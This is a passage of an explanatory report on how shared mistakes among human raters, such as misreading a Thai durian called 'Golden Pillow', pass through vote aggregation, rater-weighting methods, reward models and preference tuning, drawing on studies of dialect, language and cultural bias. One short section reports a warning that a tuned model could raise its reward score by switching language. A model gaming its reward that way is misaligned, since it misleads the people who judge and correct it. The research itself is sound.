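Later research points to similar problems in North Africa. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit, studied the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic, a group of dialects with about 100 million speakers. According to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), the researchers interviewed moderators, company representatives and digital rights advocates, held focus groups and ran an online survey. CDT's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) recommends recruiting native annotators and paying attention to which dialects moderators know. Interviews and surveys can show that a problem exists but can't give a reliable error rate.

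In its final update on the BSR recommendations, Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. After an internal assessment, Meta concluded that this would make moderation of the most serious content more precise, and it expects fewer errors. The update does not give error rates from before or after the change.

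Even if the new system works well, it only helps with posts that reach a human moderator. Meta's Arabic detection software had learned from moderators' earlier decisions, and BSR thought it had probably learned their mistakes.

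## How combining ratings turns a shared mistake into the label

Individual raters make mistakes, so developers often ask several people to judge the same item and combine their ratings, most simply by majority vote. Even without a vote, training combines the ratings, because the reward model learns one score per answer from all the raters' choices.

Combining ratings removes much of the random error. If one rater misreads an answer and another clicks the wrong button, the rest will usually outvote them. But combining ratings does not correct a shared error, which most of the pool makes in the same direction, and adding more raters can make the wrong label more likely.

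### The traveller's question, put to a vote

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 10% of a large pool are in-culture raters, who choose the fruit stall over the department store 95% of the time. The other 90% choose the fruit stall only 35% of the time. They do worse than a coin toss because the question seems to be about bedding. A rater drawn at random is then right with probability

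0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.41

A majority of three is right when at least two of its members are, which has a probability of 0.41³ + 3 × 0.41² × 0.59, or about 37%. The table shows the probability of a correct majority for larger groups and, for comparison, for a pool where the outsiders have no idea and guess.

| Raters voting | Right answer wins if outsiders are right 35% of the time | Right answer wins if outsiders guess |
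|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 55% |
| 3 | 37% | 57% |
| 5 | 33% | 58% |
| 101 | 3% | 82% |

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains both columns. If voters judge independently, adding voters makes the majority more reliable when each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable when each is more likely to be wrong. When the outsiders guess, their votes roughly cancel and the 10% who know the fruit decide the result, but the vote fails when the outsiders share a plausible wrong answer.

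The raters in this example never confer, but their independence doesn't protect the vote. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is mainly about the conditions raters work in, explains why with a simple formula. If some condition shifts the choices behind a share f of the ratings by δ, the average shifts by fδ, however many ratings the developer collects. Here 90% of the ratings come from people who don't know the fruit, which lowers their accuracy by 60 percentage points. The whole pool's accuracy therefore falls by 54 points, from 95% to 41%.

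Raters who work for the same vendor in the same region may also make similar mistakes. That correlation leaves the average shift unchanged but makes a large pool less informative than it looks. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 50, with a correlation of only 0.05 within each group, provide about as much information as 290 independent raters under the standard formula for clustered samples. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

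Voting starts to help once the average rater is right more than half the time. With the numbers above, the in-culture share must pass 25%, since 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.50. If outsiders chose the fruit stall only 10% of the time, the share would have to pass 47%. A developer can't reach such shares for every culture by recruiting more widely, because at most three cultures can each make up more than a quarter of the pool, leaving aside people who belong to several.

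### From a small lead to a near certainty

Now suppose the developer skips the vote and trains a reward model on the individual choices. The Bradley–Terry formula fits a pair best when the share of choices it predicts equals the share that raters actually made. The fruit stall's score minus the department store's score therefore settles at

ln(0.41 / 0.59) = −0.36

The gap is negative, so the wrong answer has the higher score, assuming the training data contain many ratings of this pair or of very similar ones. If the developer kept only the majority choice of five raters, 33% of the labels would favour the fruit stall and the gap would widen to −0.69.

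The reward model would learn the same gap if raters who all know durian split 59 to 41 over the hotel manager's notice, even though neither choice would be a mistake.

Preference tuning can then exaggerate the gap. If the tuning algorithm finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, the result is

tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / τ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and τ is again the price of moving away from the starting model. Take τ = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often. The gap of −0.36 becomes −3.6 inside the exponential, which puts the odds at about 38 to 1 against the fruit stall. The tuned model gives the right answer about 2.6% of the time.

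Tuning would also worsen a starting model that usually gave the right answer. If it recommended the fruit stall 90% of the time before tuning, it would do so only about 19% of the time afterwards. With τ = 1, the model that started at even odds would recommend the fruit stall 41% of the time, exactly as often as the raters chose it. The weaker the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the more the tuned model exaggerates whichever answer the raters chose more often. Actual training stops short of this ideal solution, and reward models don't fit every pair exactly, so real effects could be much smaller.

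Random error is much less harmful than a shared mistake. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the correct answer in another pair, a gap of ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, the correct answer still has 74% of them, and the gap shrinks to 1.05. The same tuning formula, again with τ = 0.1 and even starting odds, still gives the correct answer a probability of more than 99.99%. Random flips move a split towards 50–50, but they can't reverse it unless they affect more than half the labels.

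### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

A developer usually tests a reward model on pairs of answers the model hasn't seen, and counts how often it scores the raters' choice higher. Suppose 2% of the test pairs resemble the traveller's question, and the same pool of raters labelled them. The developer compares two reward models that both match the raters on 75% of the ordinary pairs. On the remaining 2% of pairs, one model always scores the right answer higher and the other always scores the wrong answer higher.

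The model that is right about durian agrees with the raters on 41% of those pairs, and the model that is wrong agrees with them on 59%. Their overall scores are 74.3% and 74.7% respectively, so a developer who took these figures at face value would pick the model that is wrong about durian.

In practice, the developer would probably see no difference. With 1,000 test pairs, chance gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Even with correct labels on all 20 culture-specific pairs, the two models' scores would differ by only two points. Those pairs might also come from 20 different cultures, in which case the test would contain only one question about Thailand.

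### Checks that reward agreement

Developers often check raters by how well they agree with one another. This makes sense when errors are random, since a careless rater will often disagree with the others.

On questions like the traveller's, the same check favours the outsiders. With the numbers from the vote, an in-culture rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 42% of the time, and an outsider 53% of the time.

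This matters more when such questions make up a larger share of a rater's work. If they make up 2% of the items, and everyone agrees on 80% of the rest, both kinds of rater score about 79% overall and nobody is dismissed over the difference. The 11-point difference appears in full when the developer puts the culture-specific items in a separate queue. A developer who staffs a Thai food queue from the general pool could therefore end up dismissing the Thai raters for poor quality.

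In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling published between 2020 and 2025. They argue that projects have an incentive to remove dissenting raters or labels, because doing so raises their scores on the usual agreement statistics. They also describe workers, especially in poorer countries, who suppress what they know about their own culture and guess what the client wants, for fear of not being paid. A Thai rater who has lost pay for choosing the fruit stall has good reason to choose the department store next time. Even a perfect method of combining ratings could not then recover the rater's own judgement, because it was never recorded.

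The review also mentions that raters inside a region often flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders might label the same depictions "representative". If most of the raters are outsiders, the caricature gets the label "representative".

Munir and colleagues want developers to treat disagreement as information about the diversity of human experience. That approach would suit the hotel notice. For the traveller's question, it would keep the dissenting label for someone to check, but it could also lead developers to treat the mistaken belief that a Golden Pillow is bedding as another valid point of view.

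### Estimating who is reliable

A more sophisticated approach gives better raters more weight, but they are hard to identify when nobody has the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for medical records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient and the true answer may be unavailable.

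Their model describes each rater by a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix. For each possible true answer, the table gives the chance that the rater will choose each label. To estimate these tables, a computer can start with provisional answers, for example from a majority vote, and work out how often each rater departs from them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seemed more accurate, and uses the new answers to re-estimate the tables. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

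*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the assumptions that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that, given an item's true label, raters' errors are independent of each other and of everything else about the item. A rater who is good at recognising correct answers about shopping is therefore assumed to be equally good at recognising correct answers about durian.

Dawid and Skene's method works well on the kinds of error it was built for. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre raters, three of whom judged each item. Majority voting recovered 85.4% of the true labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7%. When raters' error rates depended on the true category, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%.

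But the method has no access to the truth, so it infers accuracy from agreement among raters, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". Suppose ten raters each judge the same several hundred items, all as misleading as the Golden Pillow. The Thai rater, who knows durian, is right 95% of the time, and the other nine are right 35% of the time.

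Two explanations fit the resulting ratings equally well. In one, the Thai rater is 95% accurate and the others are 35% accurate. In the other, every correct answer is reversed, so the Thai rater is 5% accurate and the others are 65% accurate. A computer that starts from the majority vote will settle on the second explanation, in which most raters look fairly competent.

In a choice between two answers, the method then weights a rater with accuracy a by ln(a / (1 − a)). Each outsider's accuracy of 65% gives a weight of 0.62, while the Thai rater's accuracy of 5% gives a weight of −2.94. Because that weight is negative, the method counts the Thai rater's choice of the fruit stall as strong evidence for the department store, which is worse than ignoring it. A simple majority vote, with ties broken at random, would get about 73% of these items wrong, and Dawid and Skene's method would get about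 96% wrong.

With four Thai raters out of ten, the average accuracy rises to 59%, and the same method becomes very useful. It now settles on the true explanation, gives the Thai raters a large positive weight and reverses the outsiders' votes. The turning point is again an in-culture share of 25%, where average accuracy passes one half. Mathematical guarantees for the method tend to require average accuracy above one half. One example is the limit on the error rate in the appendix to *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on building training data from imperfect sources.

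If 98% of the items in a mixed queue are ordinary and all raters are equally good at those, the method gives everyone nearly the same weight, so the Thai rater no longer gets a negative one. The method then works like a plain majority vote on the durian question, and the Thai rater is still outvoted.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists studying a culture they don't belong to face a similar problem, because they don't know the right answers to their questions or which informants know the most. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a mathematical method for estimating both at once. Acquaye and colleagues followed this method, called cultural consensus theory, for their questions about Ghana and the United States.

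Part of the inspiration came from the anthropologist James Boster, who led Aguaruna informants past growing manioc plants and asked what kind each one was. The informants who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which suggests that they knew the plants.

In the theory, each informant i has a competence D_i, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Informants who don't know guess among L possible answers. Two informants can therefore match because both know the answer, because one knows it and the other guesses right, or because both guess the same thing. Adding up these cases gives

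P(i and j match) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

The researcher can calculate the product of two people's competences from how often their answers match. In one test, two students gave the same answer to 34 of 40 true-or-false questions, or 85%. With two possible answers (L = 2), the product of their competences is 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. One pair isn't enough to separate the two competences, but three or more informants provide enough pairs to estimate each person's competence, D. The method then weights each person's answers by ln((1 + D) / (1 − D)) and adds them up.

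Romney and colleagues assume that the same answers are correct for all informants because the informants share a culture, that informants answer independently, and that each informant's competence is the same on every question, so the questions are equally difficult.

When these conditions hold, the method works well. Forty-one students at a Californian university answered the 40 general knowledge questions. The researchers estimated each student's competence from agreement alone, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the competences calculated from the real answers. The responses of just four students, two of whom had rather low competence, were enough to recover 37 of the 40 answers.

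With all 41 students' answers, the method got one question wrong. The statement that Burton was the surname of the star of *Spartacus* is false, but most of the students thought it was true. "We can never guard against such errors completely," the researchers wrote. The students were, on the whole, well informed, and the estimates of their competence did not reveal their shared error on that question.

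The theory does not account for people who are systematically wrong. Competence ranges from 0, for someone who always guesses, to 1. An outsider who chooses the fruit stall 35% of the time would need a competence of 2 × 0.35 − 1 = −0.30. Romney and colleagues warn that the method works poorly when informants have such "negative" competence, meaning that they "know" incorrect answers.

The researchers provide a check that Dawid and Skene's basic model lacks. If everyone shares one culture, a single factor should explain the pattern of agreement, and everyone should have a positive value on it. They applied this check to informants' answers about 27 diseases in Guatemala. On whether each disease was contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second only 8%. On whether each disease needed a hot or a cold remedy, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of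 the 23 informants had negative values on the first. The researchers concluded that these informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

The check would flag the ten raters in the Thai queue, because the Thai rater would have a negative value and the nine outsiders positive ones, but it can't show which side is right. In Guatemala, the researchers also analysed only the 12 informants with positive values, in case they formed a culture of their own, and still found no coherent pattern. In the Thai queue, the same step would remove the one person who knows durian and leave nine people whose answers fit a single factor.

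Those nine would agree only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.09. Romney and colleagues advise against using the method when the average falls much below 0.3, so a careful researcher would not use it here. But if the misconception were stronger, and the outsiders were right only 10% of the time, their average correlation would be about 0.64. That is well above that level and close to the 0.69 that the Guatemalan informants reached on contagion.

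In one sense the method would be working properly, because it recovers the beliefs that respondents share, and the nine outsiders do share the belief that a pillow is bedding. Anthropologists ask a culture's own members about that culture. If a developer instead asks a general pool of raters about Thailand, the method recovers that pool's beliefs about Thailand.

### Evidence from rating projects

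Three works from 2026 each examine part of how raters' judgements become final labels. None of them tests raters from outside a culture on facts specific to it.

In *The disciplinary soul of AI*, Ahmed (2026) describes watching six expert raters in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim, all native speakers of Bangla. They scored more than 4,000 online posts about religious conflict in Bangladesh and West Bengal for toxicity, from one to ten. One post claimed it was hard to put the hijab and peace together, and told readers to pick one and ban the other.

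In the rating software, raters had to judge whether a post explicitly threatened physical harm, or attacked a named group for its race or religion. This post did neither openly, so the rules pointed towards a two or a three. According to Ahmed, the rater recognised it as the kind of sentence that comes before real violence, but followed the rules. Most of the raters were students from low-income families who needed the money, and they understood that they could lose the work if they hesitated.

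In this case the developer had found a rater with the right knowledge, but the label still left out what she knew. A project can therefore employ only raters from the relevant culture and still produce the labels an outsider would have given. Ahmed, who also worked on *The Consensus Trap*, describes this in an essay about one room and mainly one post. The essay doesn't show how often the rules overrode a rater's knowledge, or what labels the same posts would have received under looser rules.

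A developer can also lose information by keeping only one answer per question. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three raters, so keeping only one would discard at least one answer that most raters accepted.

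That percentage is less striking given that the raters accepted 65% of all the answers. If each rater had accepted each answer at random with a 65% probability, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. However, Chua and colleagues found no sign that raters who accepted more answers were accepting less popular ones. Picking one winner still discards answers that most raters accepted. But the evidence that those answers expressed distinct local viewpoints comes from the raters' written reasons, which the researchers illustrate with a few examples.

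The participants were judging their own country, and the instructions told them there was "no single correct answer". The results therefore reflect differences of value and interpretation, and provide little evidence about errors from unfamiliarity. One example, involving a village proverb, is more relevant. The discarded answer explained the proverb as a gentle invitation, not a personal insult, and two of the three raters accepted that reading. A rater who didn't know the proverb might well have missed that meaning.

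The paper opens with the example of asking people when Malaysia became independent. One person may say 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater who had heard only of 1957 would mark 1963 wrong. If most raters had heard only of 1957, the label would record their gap in knowledge as a preference for that answer.

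Removing unreliable raters can also change many labels, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in a position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They looked for people who gave very different scores to the same or nearly the same content. In the PRISM data, one person rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings by 100 people, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

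Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

This is good evidence that inconsistency isn't always random error that cancels out. It doesn't show that the new labels are more accurate, because no one had verified answers to compare them with. Removing a random group of raters would also change some close verdicts. Part of the link with leniency could come from the scale, since a rater who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

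Culture probably explains little of the pattern, since demographic characteristics hardly predicted who was inconsistent and the reactor prompts needed no local knowledge. Ghafouri and colleagues note that their checks can't catch people who interpret the rating criteria differently from others but do so consistently. The checks would also miss people who consistently misunderstand the content. A rater who took "Golden Pillow" to mean bedding every time, however the prompt was worded, would appear to be among the most reliable in the pool.

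## What reward models and tuned models learn

A rater who chooses the department store produces one wrong label. Whether a chatbot later gives travellers the same advice depends on what the reward model learns from all its labels and how closely preference tuning follows the reward model.

Developers have released many reward models, and some language models saved before and after tuning, so researchers can examine both steps. They have found that reward models are less accurate for some dialects and cultures than for others, and that tuned models lean towards American customs and opinions. Tracing these patterns to raters' mistakes is much harder, because the text a model was trained on before anyone rated its answers could also produce them.

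### A dialect that lowers the score

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. People had picked the better answer for some items, and for others it came from a stronger model. The researchers left out the programming questions and kept 1,843 items, nearly all in mainstream English.

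A program then rewrote every prompt and answer in the dialect. Ten rules changed the grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and ten more changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. In earlier research, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated texts rewritten with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping their meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

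All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the rewriting. Their accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, 4 on average, and the drop was statistically reliable for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied "1234" when the question about the PIN used mainstream wording, but reversed that ranking when the question was in dialect. The right choice doesn't depend on the user's grammar, so the model made a mistake.

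Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two versions of each answer. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no reliable difference.

Reward models normally score answers to prompts, so the human-written texts, which had no prompts, were a poor fit. In the first set, a program translated mainstream English into dialect, while in the second, people translated dialect into mainstream English. Stiff translation may therefore explain part of the lower scores. New pairs of answers written by speakers of the dialect would show how much of the effect comes from the dialect itself.

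The same caution applies to the finding that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. When the prompt was in dialect, all 17 models still scored the mainstream answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was only slightly larger when the prompt was in mainstream English (0.39 to 0.96), so the user's dialect made little difference to it.

It isn't obvious that a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A reward model that scores mainstream replies higher may match the preferences of many of these users, and whether to follow those preferences is a question of values. Revealing the PIN is different because it benefits no group of users.

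Raters who misread the dialect could have caused these results. Sap, Card and colleagues found in 2019 that workers called fewer tweets offensive when they knew which dialect the tweets were in. Mire and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call plausible but partial. The preference datasets contain very little African American English, so the reward models had few examples to learn from. If that is right, the raters could have labelled every pair correctly.

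### Choosing the right answer about a culture

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for testing whether reward models recognise correct content about a culture, whereas a dialect test keeps the content and changes the wording. CARB has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each represented by a language, in four domains: everyday knowledge, values, safety, and language (mainly idioms).

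For each prompt, a reward model scores four answers, only one of which counts as right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Strong language models wrote the right answers using accurate reference material about the culture. For the wrong answers, the researchers gave models reference material that didn't match. Three people checked 200 sets for each culture and agreed on more than 80% of them.

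The table shows accuracy for the best generative model, which judges answers by writing text, and the best classifier-based model, which outputs a single score. The last column shows the average for the ten highest-ranked models.

| Language of the culture | Qwen3-235B (generative) | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (classifier) | Average of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
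| Chinese | 81.4% | 74.9% | 76.6% |
| Japanese | 78.1% | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| Korean | 76.4% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Thai | 79.8% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| Russian | 78.0% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| Vietnamese | 78.4% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| English | 71.5% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.9% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 67.6% | 67.5% |

The English items were among the hardest, and the top ten models did better on Thai items. If raters' ignorance of other cultures were the main influence on these scores, the English items should have been the easiest. This is weak evidence against the influence of raters, because the items weren't matched for difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that the right and wrong answers to the English items differed only subtly, which made them especially hard for the generative models.

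Reward models did best on safety and worst on values. The value prompts come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects like religion and family. An answer to such a question can be free of false statements and still count as wrong because it fits another country's opinions better. The everyday knowledge items are closer to the traveller's question.

Zhang and colleagues then tested what the scores depend on, using 100 everyday knowledge items each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. In one version of an answer, they changed the central cultural fact but kept the name of the culture, which in the traveller's case would be like turning the Thai durian into a Thai mango. In separate versions, they kept the fact but deleted the culture's name (such as "Thai"), rephrased the sentences or translated the answer into another language.

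A good reward model's score should change a lot in response to the mango and hardly at all in response to the missing word. Three of the ten reward models behaved this way, and they were among the highest-scoring on the benchmark. The other seven were more sensitive to the superficial changes. Such a model might reward an answer for mentioning Thailand even though it names the wrong fruit. Some of these superficial changes do matter to users, though. Someone who asks in Arabic and gets an answer in English has reason to complain, even if the facts are right.

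Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the language models it trains. They tuned 17 copies of the same model, each with a different reward model, and tested them on three sets of questions about cultures. The benchmark score accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the test results.

This is good evidence that the choice of reward model affects the tuned chatbot. Since the starting model was always the same, the differences between the tuned models came mainly from the reward models. GPT-4o graded two of the three tests and may have made errors of its own, but the third had fixed answers. However, the experiment doesn't show whether raters caused the differences between the reward models. The 17 reward models had different base models, training data and settings, and any of these could have made some of them better judges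 of culture. The benchmark's wrong answers were also created for the test, and nobody knows how closely they resemble answers that real raters have wrongly preferred.

### Higher scores for unfamiliar languages

Reward models that learned to distrust whatever their raters found unfamiliar might give low scores to answers in languages that few raters read. Reward models are less accurate in such languages. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into more than 20 languages and found that every reward model tested picked the better answer less often than in English. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for generative models and more than 8% for the other types.

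The benchmark excludes items that depend on concepts specific to English, so it tests a reward model's language ability more than its cultural knowledge. That may be why its scores, unlike CARB's, hardly predicted how well the 17 tuned models handled cultural questions.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used translated items to compare the scores that the same content received in 23 languages from four reward models and four language models that rated answers from 1 to 5. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to get the highest scores, while English, French and Italian versions were near the bottom. For the reward models, the correlation between a language's share of the web and its average score was −0.81, so answers tended to score higher in languages with less text online.

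A reward model can score the same answer differently in different languages, which matters wherever a developer filters answers with a fixed cut-off. In one test, a reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one item, a user asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English and failed the cut-off, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed. The model still ranked the better answer first in both languages, so a test that only compares answers within a language would not have revealed the problem.

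Such a shift can survive training because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If every Hindi answer's score included the same bonus, the bonus would cancel out in any pair of Hindi answers, so no label on such a pair could correct it. The bonus also cancels in preference tuning when all the candidate answers to a prompt are in the same language. It can do harm when the candidates are in different languages, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could then learn to raise its score by switching language.

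The researchers suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain. Across languages, scores were higher where the text was less predictable to the models, with a correlation of 0.81. But within a single language, less predictable answers to ordinary chat prompts mostly got lower scores. The results therefore fit neither a general penalty for unfamiliar text nor a general bonus for it.

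Zhou and colleagues say professionals made the translations, but Gureja and colleagues say Google Translate produced them and people then checked and filtered them. Differences in translation quality could explain some of the shift, although clumsy translation would be more likely to lower a score than raise it.

### Models before and after tuning

The most direct way to find out what tuning does is to test the same model before and after it. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) does this for four chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models from 2023. These models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because it examines supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, separately from the preference tuning that follows.

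The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to guess the word from the hints. Before tuning, the models were right about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. After supervised fine-tuning, one version of Mistral gained 29 percentage points on American transcripts, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones. The largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.

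Tuning may not have created all of this gap. A model that guesses 5% of the words correctly can't show a 17-point difference between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to play the game, which may have exposed differences in their comprehension of the dialects that were already there.

Preference tuning, the only stage that uses ratings, had a much smaller effect. It reliably widened the American lead in one model, Zephyr. For three of the four chat models, including Zephyr, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than human raters. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human raters, but Meta never released the version from before preference tuning, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the two stages.

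Tuning mostly helped in other languages. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never became reliably worse, even though the developers had aimed at English. One reason was that about 13% of one model's example answers turned out to be in other languages. Only 71 of that model's more than one million examples were in Bengali, and in that language all four chat models got worse at a second test, finding answers in a passage. The examples are an obvious explanation for these changes, and it doesn't involve raters.

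Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. All the tuned models moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Nigeria, China and Jordan. These are matters of opinion, so the shift doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

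The researchers gave the reward model behind Starling, one of the chat models, 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in the answer with each of 181 countries. Its ranking closely matched how favourably Americans had rated the same countries in a 2017 poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the language model trained with it still ranked countries much as its base model had.

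Ryan and colleagues suggest that the tuning prompts contained few questions of this kind, so the reward model's scoring of countries had no effect on the tuned model. In the CARB experiment, by contrast, the reward models' cultural knowledge did affect the tuned models. A reward model that misjudges answers about durian may therefore do no damage if the tuning prompts include nothing similar. Developers can't count on this, because they now tune on far more varied prompts than in 2023.

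### Thanksgiving in Chinese

Users notice cultural defaults most easily when they ask a short question without naming a country. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models in 11 languages to list ten items of various kinds, including public holidays, songs and mountains. When they asked ChatGPT in Chinese for ten public holidays, its list included Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day.

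They counted how many of the ten items belonged to the culture of the language.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.5 | 1.2 |

A list of holidays that includes Thanksgiving is a poor answer for most people who ask in Chinese, even though it contains nothing false when the question doesn't say whose holidays it means. Wang and colleagues found that the score in Chinese fell from 7.0 for text-davinci-003 to 1.0 for ChatGPT, so the later model was not simply missing the information. They also found that naming the culture in the prompt improved the answers a good deal.

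They blame the defaults mainly on the large share of English in the training data, and mention OpenAI's largely English safety training as a possible reason the later models did worse. Their comparison can't separate the two causes, because all three models had already learned from human feedback and the later ones differed from the earliest in more than their tuning. ERNIE, which was trained on both Chinese and English data, scored 7.6 in Chinese. But its Chinese developer, Baidu, may also have used Chinese raters and guidelines, so that score can't separate the effects of training data and tuning either.

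These results describe OpenAI's models of 2023 and say little about how its current ones list holidays.

### When a model's opinions change

Newer research also finds that much of the change happens before preference tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through both stages. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions that called for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

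Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised one Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of that rise came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on a different set of examples made it more supportive of immigration.

Preference tuning then changed the answers less. The researchers tuned on two popular datasets, one with human ratings from Anthropic and one with ratings by GPT-4, and concluded that this had "minimal to no" effect on values. That conclusion is a little too strong given some of their figures. With the GPT-4 ratings, the probability of a supportive answer about climate change rose by 0.20 under one tuning method and 0.27 under another, though by only 0.01 under DPO.

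Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini in which Engels and colleagues attribute the model's safety behaviour mainly to supervised fine-tuning. If the pattern is general, the people or models that write the example answers may matter more for cultural content than the raters who compare answers later, and a writer who has never heard of Monthong can't include it in an example.

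Tuning a model on material from a country also doesn't guarantee that it will represent that country better. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well models reproduced the spread of people's survey answers before and after fine-tuning for Germany or Mexico. For questions about happiness, German fine-tuning improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons within Germany, and Mexican fine-tuning did no better within Mexico. A change after tuning may therefore be weak evidence about the people who produced the training data.

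### Separating raters from other causes

A chatbot that sends the traveller to the bedding department could have learned this in several ways. In most English text a pillow is something to sleep on, so a model could make this mistake before any rater saw its answers. The reward model could have picked up the same meaning from its own base model. The raters may have had no good answer to choose from, or may have followed guidelines that favoured the literal reading. Or they may have been free to choose a good answer and picked a bad one.

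There is good evidence that the text models learn from before tuning affects their cultural preferences. In a survey, *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) describes research on models that preferred Western names and products even in Arabic. Naous and Xu traced part of this preference to the mix of text the models learned from and to the way models split words into pieces, neither of which involves raters.

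Researchers can isolate the base model's effect on a reward model by training reward models that start from different base models but use the same ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama and Gemma, Google's open model family, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had noticed a difference between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same ratings. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

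In their own experiments, Christian and colleagues kept the ratings and training settings the same. The gap between the two families narrowed early in training and then stopped closing, even after about 77,000 preference pairs. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that size. They found the same leanings in the base models, before any preference training.

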